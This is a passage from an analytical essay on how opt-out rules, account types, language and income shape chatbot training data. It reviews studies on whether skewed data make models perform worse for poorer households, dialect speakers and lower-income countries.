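| Anthropic | Those of users who allow it | Separate terms for Claude for Work and the API |
| Google | Those held while Keep Activity is on | Separate terms for work and school accounts |
| Microsoft | Those of signed-in adults who haven't opted out, except in six countries | No training on work accounts or on Copilot in Microsoft 365 apps |

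Other companies use the API to build a provider's models into their own products. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* also excludes ChatGPT for Teachers by default. The six countries Microsoft excludes are Brazil, China (except Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. These exclusions apply to the older Copilot app, since Microsoft has a separate privacy page for the version it released in August 2026.

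OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also offer a temporary or incognito mode whose conversations they don't use for training. Feedback can override a user's choice. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google collects the last 24 hours of the user's chats along with the feedback.

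### How the rules change the mix

Excluding business accounts probably removes a lot of writing by well-paid office workers, who were heavily overrepresented among early users. Work that freelancers and employees do on personal accounts stays in. Excluding education accounts affects students whose university has bought ChatGPT, but students elsewhere who use the free version may still contribute.

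Opting out probably has a similar effect, because a user has to know about the setting and find it. But distrust may matter as much as skill. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that women are more sceptical than men about what AI will do to their lives. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young American adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for them and for society. If people act on these views, opting out could remove data from women and young adults as well as from the technically skilled, but providers don't publish who opts out.

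Suppose better-off users hold 60 of every 100 conversations with a chatbot and poorer users hold 40. Half of the better-off users' conversations are on business accounts, compared with a tenth of the poorer users'. Better-off users opt out of AI training for 20 percent of their remaining conversations, and poorer users for 5 percent.

| | Better-off users | Poorer users | Better-off share |
|---|---|---|---|
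| All conversations | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Without business accounts | 30 | 36 | 45% |
| Without opt-outs | 24 | 34 | 41% |

These invented numbers show that a group can hold most of the conversations and still supply a minority of the training data. Other rules could reverse this result. Microsoft, for example, excludes people who haven't signed in, who may include many users of shared or borrowed devices. If that rule removed half of the poorer users' remaining conversations and none of the better-off users', the better-off users' share of the training data would go back up to 58 percent.

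The rules could therefore lead chatbot companies to collect more training data from Ines than from Colin, whereas a web crawl collects more from Colin. Colin's employer may pay for a business account, and as a blogger he is likely to have heard of the opt-out. Ines may never have opened the settings. But if she and her brother share an account on their phone and he turns training off, it is off for her too.

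Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* said the company trains on consumer conversations because they add "greater breadth and diversity" and can teach a model colloquial phrases and local references. That is plausible for people like Ines, but not for Nigerians or Brazilians, whose conversations Microsoft excludes. Microsoft at first excluded the European Economic Area too, though its later list of exclusions doesn't mention it. A change in one company's legal position can add or remove a whole region's conversations.

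### Who uses chatbots at all

Pew reported in June 2026 that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). A national total can't show whether rich and poor people adopted them equally. On gender, Park found that American men and women now use chatbots at similar rates, though men use them more often.

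*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, including people who don't use chatbots, between May and August 2025. It counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past 12 months as a user.

| Group | Share who used a chatbot | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates, compared with non-graduates | 85% and 71% | 1.7 |
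| Higher social position, compared with lower | 86% and 78% | 1.7 |
| Women, compared with men | 75% and 87% | 0.4 |
| Aged 65 and over, compared with 18 to 34 | 61% and 92% | 0.1 |

The percentages come from the survey's published counts. The odds ratios hold the other characteristics and region constant. Respondents reported their own social position, which Savoldi and colleagues label "income" in their regression. Age and gender made a much larger difference than education or social position.

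People who had used older tools such as machine translation and voice assistants were also more likely to use a chatbot, with each additional kind of tool associated with 1.9 times the odds. Adjusting for this experience reduced the education and gender gaps only slightly. The gender gap grew with age, from 5 percentage points among adults under 35 to 17 points among those aged 65 and over.

The survey by Savoldi and colleagues can't show how many Italians use chatbots. People found it through social media, newspapers and friends, and 69 percent of respondents were graduates, compared with 15 percent of the population. The researchers checked their results by weighting for gender, age and region, but not for education. Weighting graduates and non-graduates by their shares of the population would lower the share of users from 80 to about 73 percent. Even that is probably too high, because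 people with no interest in chatbots had little reason to answer.

Savoldi and colleagues argue that the real gaps are probably wider than the ones they found, since even their well-educated, well-connected respondents showed large differences. This is reasonable for non-graduates, because those who find and finish an online survey about AI are likely to be keener on technology than most non-graduates. But if the graduates who took part were unusually keen too, the survey could have overstated the gaps.

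### Whether the gaps are narrowing

ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, and more than a billion people now use AI chatbots. This growth has not closed the gap between rich and poor countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites an estimate that people in low-income countries made less than 1 percent of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. It also cites reports from a Microsoft institute that adoption grew twice as fast in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, as in the Global South in the second half of 2025, and that the gap was still widening in early 2026.

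OpenAI's 2025 paper *How People Use ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT was growing fastest in lower- and middle-income countries, according to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026). The gap between richer and poorer countries could still be widening, because use can grow proportionally faster in poorer countries while the difference in percentage points increases, as happened with internet use among Hispanic and other Americans between 1994 and 2001. OpenAI's figures also cover only its own product.

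In the United States, the gender gap in adoption has closed, but a gap remains in how often men and women use chatbots. The Italian survey was conducted only once, so it can't show whether differences by education or social position are shrinking. These differences could shrink quickly if late adopters follow early ones, as Leigh and Atkinson expected with the internet. In low-income countries, most people are still offline, so chatbot use can't catch up unless internet access does.

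### How often people use them, and how much they type

Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025), in *The AI Gap*, surveyed 1,000 native English speakers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nearly all had to live in the United States or Britain to take part. Respondents placed themselves on a ten-rung social ladder, and the researchers classed rungs 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle class and 8 to 10 as upper class. After a first main round of 501 people drew mostly middle-class respondents, the researchers recruited another 380 from the two ends of the ladder. The rest came from pilot rounds.

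Upper-class respondents used chatbots more often. Their numbers rose across the frequency categories from "never" to "every day", while the numbers of lower-class respondents fell from "rarely" to "every day". The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Bassignana and colleagues call the association strong, but their test result converts to a modest 0.18 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). Many lower-class respondents therefore used chatbots often, and many upper-class respondents didn't.

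The three groups were about equally likely to use a smartphone every day, but laptop and tablet use rose with class. A laptop makes it easier to edit a report or write code, so equipment may explain part of the difference in what people do with chatbots, though the study didn't test this.

Bassignana and colleagues also asked for the last ten questions or requests that each person had sent to a chatbot, and collected 6,482.

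| | Lower | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean words per prompt | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Mean concreteness (1 is abstract, 5 is concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Prompts with a greeting or polite phrase such as "thank you" | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Prompts with a question word such as "how" | 46.6% | 43.5% | 45.4% |

Lower-class respondents' prompts were on average 47 percent longer than those of upper-class respondents, so an upper-class user would have to send 47 percent more prompts to type the same number of words. The survey recorded how often people used chatbots, from "never" to "every day", but not how many prompts they sent, so the study can't show which group types more in total. A few people who paste in long documents could also raise a group's average prompt length considerably.

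Bassignana and colleagues suggest that upper-class people need fewer words because they have a wider vocabulary, but their data give this little support, since several measures of vocabulary showed no significant difference between the groups. People who use a chatbot daily may instead have learned that a short request works.

The differences in wording are small. Bassignana and colleagues measured concreteness using a list of 40,000 English words that people had rated on a five-point scale. The lower and upper groups differ by 0.09 points, about 2 percent of the scale's range. This difference is statistically significant, but nobody reading two prompts would notice it. The difference in greetings and polite phrases isn't significant, even though the paper's abstract presents it as a finding.

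A simple program that used only the words in the prompts scored 39 out of 100 at identifying the writer's class, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class. Prompts therefore contain some information about class, but not enough to sort individuals reliably.

### Work, school and everything else

In the same survey, middle- and upper-class respondents used chatbots more for work and study, and lower-class respondents used them more for entertainment. Lower-class respondents also did more brainstorming, general conversation and general-knowledge questions, while the other two groups did more writing, summarizing, coding and data analysis. These associations are about 0.1 on the same scale, weaker than the one with frequency of use. The tests also treat each box a person ticked as if it came from a different person, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

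The groups often asked about the same subjects, such as money and jobs, but in different circumstances. One lower-class respondent asked how to reduce debt, and one upper-class respondent asked how long to invest for. Lower-class respondents wanted work that required no experience, while upper-class respondents asked about managing a team. The same number of conversations about finance could therefore give a provider far more examples about investments than about debt, or the reverse.

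This evidence has clear limits. People on Prolific are comfortable with computers and may use chatbots more than most. Some may have had a chatbot invent the prompts they submitted. Most people also compare themselves with their peers and choose a rung near the middle of the social ladder. Someone who answers surveys at £9 an hour and chooses rung 8 may have little in common with a wealthy lawyer. The comparisons don't adjust for age or gender, which in Italy mattered more than social position.

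Among Italian users, training in AI predicted more frequent use of chatbots for learning, creating content and finding ideas, but not for looking up facts or for leisure. Work or study accounted for 60 percent of graduates' activities, compared with 44 percent of non-graduates'. Women used chatbots for fewer kinds of activity than men, but a larger share of those activities was for work or study. Training may teach people better ways to use a chatbot, but people who already want to use one for work are also more likely to seek training.

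Savoldi and colleagues treat looking up facts as a passive use, partly because chatbots make mistakes. DiMaggio and colleagues counted finding information online among the uses that might improve a person's position. Older Italians look up facts more often, and whether this puts them at a disadvantage therefore depends partly on how reliable chatbots' answers are. Savoldi and colleagues present their classification as exploratory.

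### Copilot in rich and poor countries

Logs record what people typed, so they don't depend on people's memory. Daepp and Slaughter studied conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from April to September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users in each of 227 countries and territories, and up to 20 conversations per user. The sample included 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations. They excluded people with fewer than five conversations, so the results describe only repeat users.

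A language model sorted the conversations into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care and leisure. Its labels matched well with those the human reviewers had agreed on. In two thirds of the countries, schooling was the main use for more than half of the users.

| Main use | Rank correlation with GDP per person |
|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.64 |
| Paid work | −0.38 |
| Leisure | 0.69 |

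People in poorer countries used Copilot more for school and work and less for fun. Early internet studies found the opposite when they compared privileged and less privileged users, as did Bassignana and colleagues within two rich countries.

The results can all be right, because one study compares countries and the others compare people. In a country where few people are online, a university student who uses Copilot may be among the most privileged. Daepp and Slaughter similarly suggest that students may adopt chatbots first and that poorer countries may be at an earlier stage of adoption. They also suggest that workers in rich countries may have moved to paid chatbots for work and still use Copilot for leisure. Another possibility is that people in poorer countries need more help with schooling. The logs can't distinguish between these explanations.

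The sample is also a poor guide to the make-up of Copilot's training data. A small island and a country of a billion people could each contribute 250 users, so the sample is suitable for comparing countries but not for estimating how much text each one supplies. Microsoft's current rules would also exclude schoolchildren under 18, so some of the conversations about schooling in a log like this would never be used to train a model.

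### Complete histories from four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella asked ChatGPT users to donate their full conversation histories. They recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a marketplace for small online jobs, and received 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026.

In each of the four countries, personal use made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations. Across all four, work accounted for about 21 percent and coursework for about 20 percent. In India, work made up 18.5 percent, compared with the 27 percent OpenAI reported for ChatGPT worldwide.

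Each country also had its own common topics. Health was the largest in India and Brazil, at 8 and 9 percent of conversations, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan, at 7 percent. Current affairs made up 7 percent in Nigeria. Ways of earning money online made up nearly 6 percent in India and Pakistan, but the sample probably inflates this share, because everyone in it was already earning money online.

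Two thirds of the donors were men, and many were students. Few had salaried office jobs, so the low share of work-related use may reflect who took part rather than how people in these countries use ChatGPT. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recorded age and gender but not income or education, so they can't compare richer and poorer users within a country.

Donors contributed unevenly, with a mean of 162 conversations each but a median of 60. A provider that trained on every conversation equally would learn much more from a minority of heavy users than from everyone else, as with posts on a forum.

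Providers' own reports cover far more people. In a report on India, OpenAI found that users there ask about coding at roughly three times the global median rate. Anthropic's reports show that Claude's use is concentrated in high-income markets. Outsiders can't reanalyse either company's data, and OpenAI infers gender from users' names, which works poorly for many Indian names.

### Which languages people type in

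English dominates chatbot conversations even where few people speak it. Daepp and Slaughter found that in Africa, Asia and Oceania, the share of Copilot users who wrote mainly in English generally exceeded the estimated share of the population who knew English. In Europe and the Americas, it generally fell below that share.

Languages in which models scored poorly on a test of knowledge and reasoning hardly appeared in the logs. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers but appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Use began to rise only for languages in which models averaged about 65 percent on the test. African languages, in which models averaged 41 percent, were almost absent.

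People may use English with chatbots because the models perform poorly in their own languages, or because the speakers of those languages who are online are the ones with the most schooling in English. In either case, a provider collects little text in the languages where its model most needs improvement, and conversation data may then repeat the web's language imbalance. Models have improved in many languages since 2024, so newer logs might look different.

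Language also varies with what people use chatbots for. Among the donated Indian conversations, 89 percent of those in which users mainly asked for a task, such as writing a CV, were in English, compared with 69 percent of those in which they mainly shared feelings or personal experiences. Most of this difference came from the topics, since the two kinds of conversation hardly differed in language when they were about the same topic. Everyday Hindi is therefore more likely to appear in conversations about families and worries than in job applications, and people may have the most reason to keep those personal conversations out of training data.

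In Italy, 57 percent of graduates who used chatbots sometimes wrote to them in English, compared with 38 percent of non-graduates. A provider that counted only conversations in Italian would miss some of what Italian graduates contribute.

### How well access and use describe chatbots

The distinction between access and use describes the American gender gap well, because men and women are now equally likely to use chatbots but don't use them equally often. It describes non-users less well. Of the 373 non-users in Savoldi and colleagues' survey, 40 percent lacked knowledge or skill, and 60 percent had decided against chatbots or saw no use for them. In the first group, 70 percent said help with understanding and using chatbots might lead them to adopt one. Nearly a third of the second group said nothing would. Free access would change little for these people, and low adoption among them isn't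 necessarily a disadvantage.

Savoldi and colleagues worry about a loop in which developers train models on current users' conversations, making the models better at those users' tasks and less relevant to everyone else. They cite American evidence that planning care, housework and practical problems matter more to non-users than writing and coding do. The loop is plausible, but its strength depends on how much conversation data affects a model, and developers can also pay for examples of the missing tasks.

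Chatbot conversations are also harder to classify as valuable or recreational than website visits, such as a visit to a games site in 2000. One of the researchers read 400 of the donated conversations that software had classified as mainly expressive, and almost all of them also contained a request. One person described a long-distance relationship and then asked whether the age difference would be acceptable in India. Another listed symptoms before asking what a new medicine did.

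The distinction between access and use also leaves out whether a provider may keep what someone types and train on it. A survey of both would rank an employee who uses a chatbot all day through work far ahead of someone who asks one question a week, even if the employee contributes nothing to training data and the other person contributes every question.

Nobody outside the companies can say how often this happens. The policies state which conversations a provider may use, but not which ones it selects, how it filters them or how much weight each gets. Providers know a user's country, language and account type, but they don't publish a breakdown of the conversations they train on by these categories. They may not know users' income or education, and OpenAI and Microsoft remove personal details before training. To find out, a provider could ask a random sample of its users about their education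 and income and, with their permission, check how many of their conversations it had used.

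## Experiments on whether unequal data make unequal models

Unequal training data would matter much less if finished models worked equally well for everyone. People arguing about this often merge three claims that each need a different kind of study.

| Claim | Study it needs |
|---|---|
| Models perform worse for people who are scarce in the training data | A test that reports results by group and is equally hard for every group |
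| The skewed data cause the gap | Models that differ only in their training data |
| Changing the data fixes it | The same comparison, using a change that a developer could afford, with a record of what gets worse |

A gap in a model's performance does not establish that skewed data caused it. An image model might fail on pictures of dark kitchens because objects are hard to make out in dim light, whatever data it was trained on. Even if skewed data did cause the gap, new data might not close it, for instance because the developer adds them too late in training.

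### Photographs from rich and poor homes

The best-known tests by income use Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects that records each family's monthly income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial cloud services, on an early version of the collection, with photographs of 117 kinds of object from 264 homes in 54 countries. Each system produced five guesses per photograph, and people in the United States judged whether any of them was right.

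Accuracy was about 10 percent lower for pictures from homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those from homes with incomes above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower for pictures from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for pictures from the United States. All six systems misidentified the soap in one Nepalese home as food. In 2023, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea found a similar accuracy gap by income in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

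DeVries and colleagues suggested that the systems failed because objects in poorer homes look different and turn up in different places, as a toothbrush does in a home without a bathroom. They also mapped three popular image collections and found far too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. Skewed data is therefore a plausible cause, but the study compared finished systems and did not vary their training data.

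Newer image models have not closed the gap. *STAMP* (2026) tested models of several types on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. The better models improved accuracy by roughly the same proportion for every income group, but they gained more percentage points for richer households, so the gap in points widened.

### When the test is part of the problem

Some of the income gap comes from Dollar Street's labels. The photographers looked for the same list of things in every home, so a picture labelled "bed" may show a straw mat, and one labelled "toothpaste" shows the charcoal that a family in Malawi uses to clean their teeth. A model that correctly identifies the charcoal is therefore marked wrong.

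In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) relabelled the collection by function, so that "bed" became an object that provides a place to sleep. They found that the original label did not match the object in 38 percent of pictures, averaged across the topics. CLIP was not changed, but with the new labels the gap in its performance between high- and low-income homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points.

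The 38 percent figure is uncertain because Nwatu and colleagues used AI models to name the objects and find the mismatches, and these models may misname objects from poor homes for the same reasons as the systems being tested. The researchers corrected 1,458 names by hand, and 21 people from seven countries accepted 90 percent of a sample of the new descriptions.

Pictures from poorer homes may also be harder for models to recognize for reasons unrelated to what they show. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same object. They noted differences in pose, size and style, and whether something blocked the view. Researchers can use notes like these to compare rich and poor homes using only similarly clear pictures. The photography explains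 the accuracy gap if it disappears in this comparison, and unfamiliar objects become a more likely explanation if it doesn't.

### Class on television

Few data sets record both what people say and their social class, so Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) used fiction in *Classist Tools*. They collected 95,000 lines from 19 television shows and films, including *The Wire*, *Trainspotting* and *The Crown*, and assigned each show or film a class based on its main characters. Three speech recognition programs made fewer errors on American shows about higher-class characters and on shows about white characters.

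The results for written language are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds the wording less predictable, and concluded that lower status leads to higher perplexity. But among American shows about white characters, average perplexity was 275 for lower-class shows, 229 for middle-class shows and 302 for upper-class shows. The upper-class figure comes from a single comedy, *Arrested Development*, so it may reflect that script more than the language of rich Americans.

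Grammar programs corrected more lines from lower-class shows, but the collection also contains far more of those lines. Some corrections changed the meaning. In a line from a *Trainspotting* character, one program changed "off the skag" ("skag" is Scottish slang for heroin) to "off the grid".

With so few shows, the effect of class is hard to separate from the other differences between them. A drama set on noisy streets may be harder to transcribe than one set in drawing rooms, whatever the speakers' class. Cercas Curry and colleagues expect that sorting the lines by character would strengthen their results, because some shows mix classes. Sorting may solve that problem, but it would not remove the noise or ensure that actors speak like the people they play.

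### The same problem in two dialects

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave language models problems in mathematics, logic, planning and algorithms, each written in Standard American English and in African American Language with the same meaning. Every family of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on the African American Language versions. Across nine small open models, accuracy was 3.1 percentage points lower.

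To see whether any unusual text would have the same effect, Yang also dropped, swapped or inserted letters in the standard version, changed its capitals, and translated it into other languages. These changes lowered accuracy by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. The models therefore lost more accuracy on a dialect that millions of people speak than on text with random typing errors.

Other varieties show similar gaps. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) summarizes studies in which models did consistently worse on Indian English and on five other underrepresented varieties of English. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1 had trouble identifying and writing in varieties such as Nigerian and Philippine English. Failing to identify a dialect is less serious than misunderstanding it, but a model that can't recognize Nigerian English will struggle to answer in it.

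Dialect is only a rough guide to socioeconomic status, since rich people speak dialects too. Accuracy scores also miss some differences in treatment. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models gave different answers to factual questions depending on how the user wrote, even though the right answer did not depend on who was asking.

### Questions about rich and poor countries

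Tests by country give less consistent results. In *MultiGlobeQA*, Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) asked nine models questions about distances, directions and borders in 201 countries and territories, and calculated the correct answers from map data. They compared results for places in high-income and low-income countries under three conditions.

| Condition | High-income lead over low-income countries |
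|---|---|
| The model answers from memory | −0.2 to 5.8 points |
| The model looks up map data itself | −8.6 to 8.6 points |
| The researchers supply the facts needed | 2.3 to 9.0 points |

The small gap in the first row means little, because the models could hardly answer the questions from memory. They got 12 to 23 percent right, less than the 29 percent they would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. When the models looked up the data, four did better on high-income countries and five on low-income ones.

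The last row is the most puzzling, since supplying the facts should remove any disadvantage from not having memorized them. But the supplied facts were typically 1.4 times as long for high-income countries, because the maps contain more detail there. Böckling and colleagues therefore can't say whether the models had learned more about richer countries or were just given more information about them. Accuracy also did not rise steadily with income, and eight of the nine models did best on middle-income countries.

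The gap is clearer for currencies. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) found that large models did 34 percent better with the currencies of high-income countries than with those of low-income countries.

### Where gaps are small or shrinking

Language made little difference in the map test. Böckling and colleagues translated the questions into 16 languages, and for the five models tested in all of them without outside data, scores in the best and worst languages differed by at most 5.7 points. That is encouraging, but the instructions and answer format stayed in English. Because the questions were first written in English, the test shows whether a model understands a question translated into Georgian, for example, but not whether it can answer questions Georgians would ask in their own words.

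Researchers keep changing the tests, so it is hard to say whether gaps have shrunk over time. A 2024 study by Google DeepMind found a gap of more than 30 points between the richest and poorest homes in Dollar Street, about three times the gap found in 2019, but the two results are not directly comparable. The newer test used different income groups, matched the pictures to fewer kinds of object, and did not have human judges count an answer as correct if any of five guesses was right.

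Gaps shrank most clearly in studies that deliberately changed something, such as the labels in Dollar Street. Such changes let researchers test what causes a gap as well as measure its size.

### From American text to American answers

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, April 2026) looks for a cause by tracing the imbalance between American and British English from the training data to the model's output. It uses 1,813 matched pairs, such as two spellings of a word or two words for the same thing.

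| Stage | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Six pretraining corpora | American spellings made up 73 to 87 percent of matches |
| 21 data sets for later training | American forms made up 76 percent of matches overall |
| Splitting words into tokens | British vocabulary needed 13 to 19 percent more tokens |
| Predicting text | All ten models tested found the British version less predictable |
| Answering questions | 66 to 79 percent of answers leaned American |

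For the prediction test, Nayeem and Rafiei compared only sentences that had the same number of tokens in both versions, so the way the words were split can't explain the difference. The preference for American forms also grew after later training in all five model families where they could make the comparison. Asking for British English reduced the preference but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4o's share of American-leaning answers to encyclopedic questions fell from 79 to 45 percent.

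The imbalance favors American English at every stage, as it would if the data caused it. But every corpus and model in the study favors American English, so there is no mostly British corpus for comparison. The researchers say that a causal claim would need a controlled intervention. A company might also deliberately choose American English for its product, and its model would then answer in American English even if the corpus were balanced.

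A bias can spread from one model to another through tokens, without the text behind it. StableLM 2, a model developed in Britain, splits all the word pairs exactly as GPT-4 does because its developers built on the American system. Yang tested whether tokens put African American Language at a disadvantage, since it takes slightly more of them per word than Standard American English. When Yang made nine models read one character at a time, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four. Word splitting therefore does not explain why these models do worse on the dialect.

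Yang also calculated how each text would adjust a model's parameters during training. On a scale where 1 means adjustments in the same direction, two dialect versions of one problem scored 0.35 on average, while unrelated problems in Standard American English scored 0.57. Yang concludes that the dialect is harder for models to learn from. But randomly changing capital letters gave a score of 0.34, so the measure may mostly reflect surface differences in the text. Yang did not train any models, so the study could not test whether more text in the dialect would close the gap.

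### Later training and whose opinions models give

Later training can hide or reverse what a model learned from the web. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models that had only been pretrained answered most like people with lower incomes. Models that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback answered more like liberal, well-educated and well-paid people.

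If privileged people dominate the web, one might have expected pretrained models to express their opinions. The change after further training fits the idea that the few people who rate answers have disproportionate influence. But the companies choose the instructions that raters follow, so the raters' own views may not explain the change.

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that six models largely reproduced the way life satisfaction varies with income, but made people seem much more alike than they are. A model can therefore be right about the average difference between rich and poor while missing most of the variation within each group. A researcher who used such a model in place of a survey would miss poor people who are satisfied with their lives and rich people who are not.

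Later training may also explain why models differ so much in how they treat social class. *SocioEval* (2026) tested 13 models for class bias, and the share of biased answers ranged from 0.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 34 percent for a small Mistral model. The models probably learned from much of the same web text, so that text alone is unlikely to explain such a wide range. *SocioEval* attributes Claude's result to safety training. However, Anthropic's models also refused to answer more often, and a biased model can avoid giving a biased answer by refusing.

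Prejudice and lack of data can call for different remedies. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) asked four models to explain mathematics and science problems to students whose backgrounds it described. All four gave more complex explanations of the same problems when the stated family income was high. For one set of Indian exam questions, the difference with GPT-4o mini was 0.43 of a school grade. Adding more text by poor students to the training data would not necessarily remove this difference, and might not be needed if developers could train the models to ignore income.

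### How many examples a group needs

Experiments that change the training data give much better evidence about causes. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, repeatedly trained small models on the same total number of examples while changing each group's share. They then fitted a formula for the error that a model makes on group g:

error for group g ≈ A / n_g^p + B / n^q + C

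Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups. A and p describe how much the group's own examples help, and B and q describe how much examples from any group help. C is the error that remains however much data the developer collects. A, B, C and the powers p and q can differ between groups, and the researchers estimate them from the results.

Suppose a speech program is trained on 10,000 recordings, of which 400 are in a minority dialect. Suppose also that its error rate for each dialect is 2 divided by the square root of the number of recordings in that dialect, plus 1 divided by the square root of the total number of recordings, plus 0.02. The error rate is then 13 percent for the minority dialect (2/20 + 1/100 + 0.02) and 5 percent for the majority dialect. Adding 1,200 minority-dialect recordings cuts the minority's error rate to 7.9 percent,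 while adding 1,200 majority-dialect recordings cuts it only to 12.9 percent. The added majority-dialect recordings also hardly help the majority, which already has plenty.

Under the formula, even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should give small groups a larger share of the training data than their share of the population, because each further example from a group helps less than the one before. If a group makes up 10 percent of the population, p is one half and the other values are the same for every group, that group should make up about 19 percent of the training data. A model trained on data in proportion to the population would be less accurate both on average and for the minority.

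Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five data sets, and the results varied widely. For pictures of animals and vehicles, performance on a group depended almost entirely on the number of examples from that group, and doubling the number of animal pictures would cut the first term for animals by 28 percent. For a model predicting who would finish an online course, the total number of examples mattered more. For students with no more than secondary schooling, doubling their own number would cut the first term by about 9 percent, while doubling the total would cut the second term by about 35 percent. These students could therefore benefit from data about graduates.

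*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) challenges the assumption that a group always benefits from more of its own data. It argues that the benefit depends on how separate the groups are inside the model, and reports results consistent with this from a range of models and data sets. Dialect would be a good test of the idea, since Yang could use the models' internal states to identify, at least 99 percent of the time, which version of a problem they had read.

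The formula can also guide data collection. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, then used it to choose the mix for a new, larger set. On average, this mix gave better results for the worse-off genre than equal shares or population shares did, without raising the overall error. But the recommended mix depended heavily on which reviews happened to be in the first sample. For the largest new set, the recommended share of history reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82 percent across ten trials. Giving underrepresented groups more weight during training sometimes helped too, though less than starting with a better mix.

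These were small models with clearly labelled groups. Most web text has no known author, so the developer of a language model can't simply look up n_g for people like Ines.

### Training on the world's captions

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, is the closest test of web data at a realistic scale. The researchers trained image models on three versions of a large web collection. The first contained only pictures with English captions, as is common practice. The second contained captions in all languages, and the third had the same pictures as the second, with every caption machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion picture-caption pairs, and the researchers trained three models on each version to allow for chance.

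Models trained on English-only data recognized 29.9 percent of Dollar Street objects in homes living on up to $200 a month and 62.4 percent in homes living on about $2,000 or more, a gap of 32.5 points. For models trained on the translated global data, the gap was 27.4 points. The models had the same design and amount of training, so the English filter must have caused the difference of about 5 points. This is direct evidence that the choice of training data affects poor households more than rich ones.

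Changing the choice of language left about five sixths of the gap in place, perhaps because the global collection still comes from the web and contains few pictures of poor homes, or because of Dollar Street's labels and harder pictures. Translation also mattered. Average accuracy on Dollar Street was 48.5 percent with English-only data, 48.8 percent with the original global captions and 50.0 percent with the translated ones. The test was in English, which may have put the multilingual models at a disadvantage.

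Training on global data lowered the models' scores on the tests that developers usually report, including ImageNet, an object recognition test whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries. Pouget and colleagues tried several ways to limit this loss, and measured the gains with a test of landmarks from 84 countries.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
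| Global, translated | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Global for five sixths of training, then English only | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| Equal mix of English-only and global data | 48.3% | 69.7% |

Ending with English data removed the loss on ImageNet but gave up more than half of the gain on landmarks. The equal mix kept most of the landmark gain and lost 0.7 points on ImageNet. However, it requires training a new model, which costs over 12 times as much as a short round of further training for a developer who already has one. Models trained on English-only data and then on global data offered a worse trade-off than models trained in the reverse order.

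The comparison supports using global data, but landmark recognition is a weak measure of how well a model handles images from poor households. A model can learn to recognize a famous tower in Tehran without seeing any pictures of the inside of a poor family's home. Pouget and colleagues do not give the Dollar Street gap for the mixed models, so the most efficient way to improve results for poor households could still differ from the best way to improve landmark recognition.

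### Adding the missing dialects

*DiaLLM* (2026) compared how different stages of training affect the way models handle English dialects. Scores on dialect tests depended largely on further pretraining, which continues training an existing model on new text, and on training with example answers. The final stage, in which a model learns which answers people prefer, hardly changed the scores but visibly changed how the models wrote. A developer who looked only at test scores could therefore miss a model that understands a dialect but always replies in standard English.

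Another approach is to convert dialect into the standard language before a program processes it. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* describes ViDia2Std, a set of more than 13,000 sentence pairs from all 63 provinces of Vietnam, and reports that this conversion improved translation and the detection of positive and negative opinions. The set is small compared with a training corpus, but people who know both varieties have to produce or check the pairs. The method also removes the dialect, and speakers may want a reply in the language they used.

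Software can produce dialect text more cheaply by applying grammatical rules to standard sentences. Yang used such text for some tests and warns that it does not come from native speakers. Training on it could teach a model an imitation of the dialect.

### Whether people want to be included

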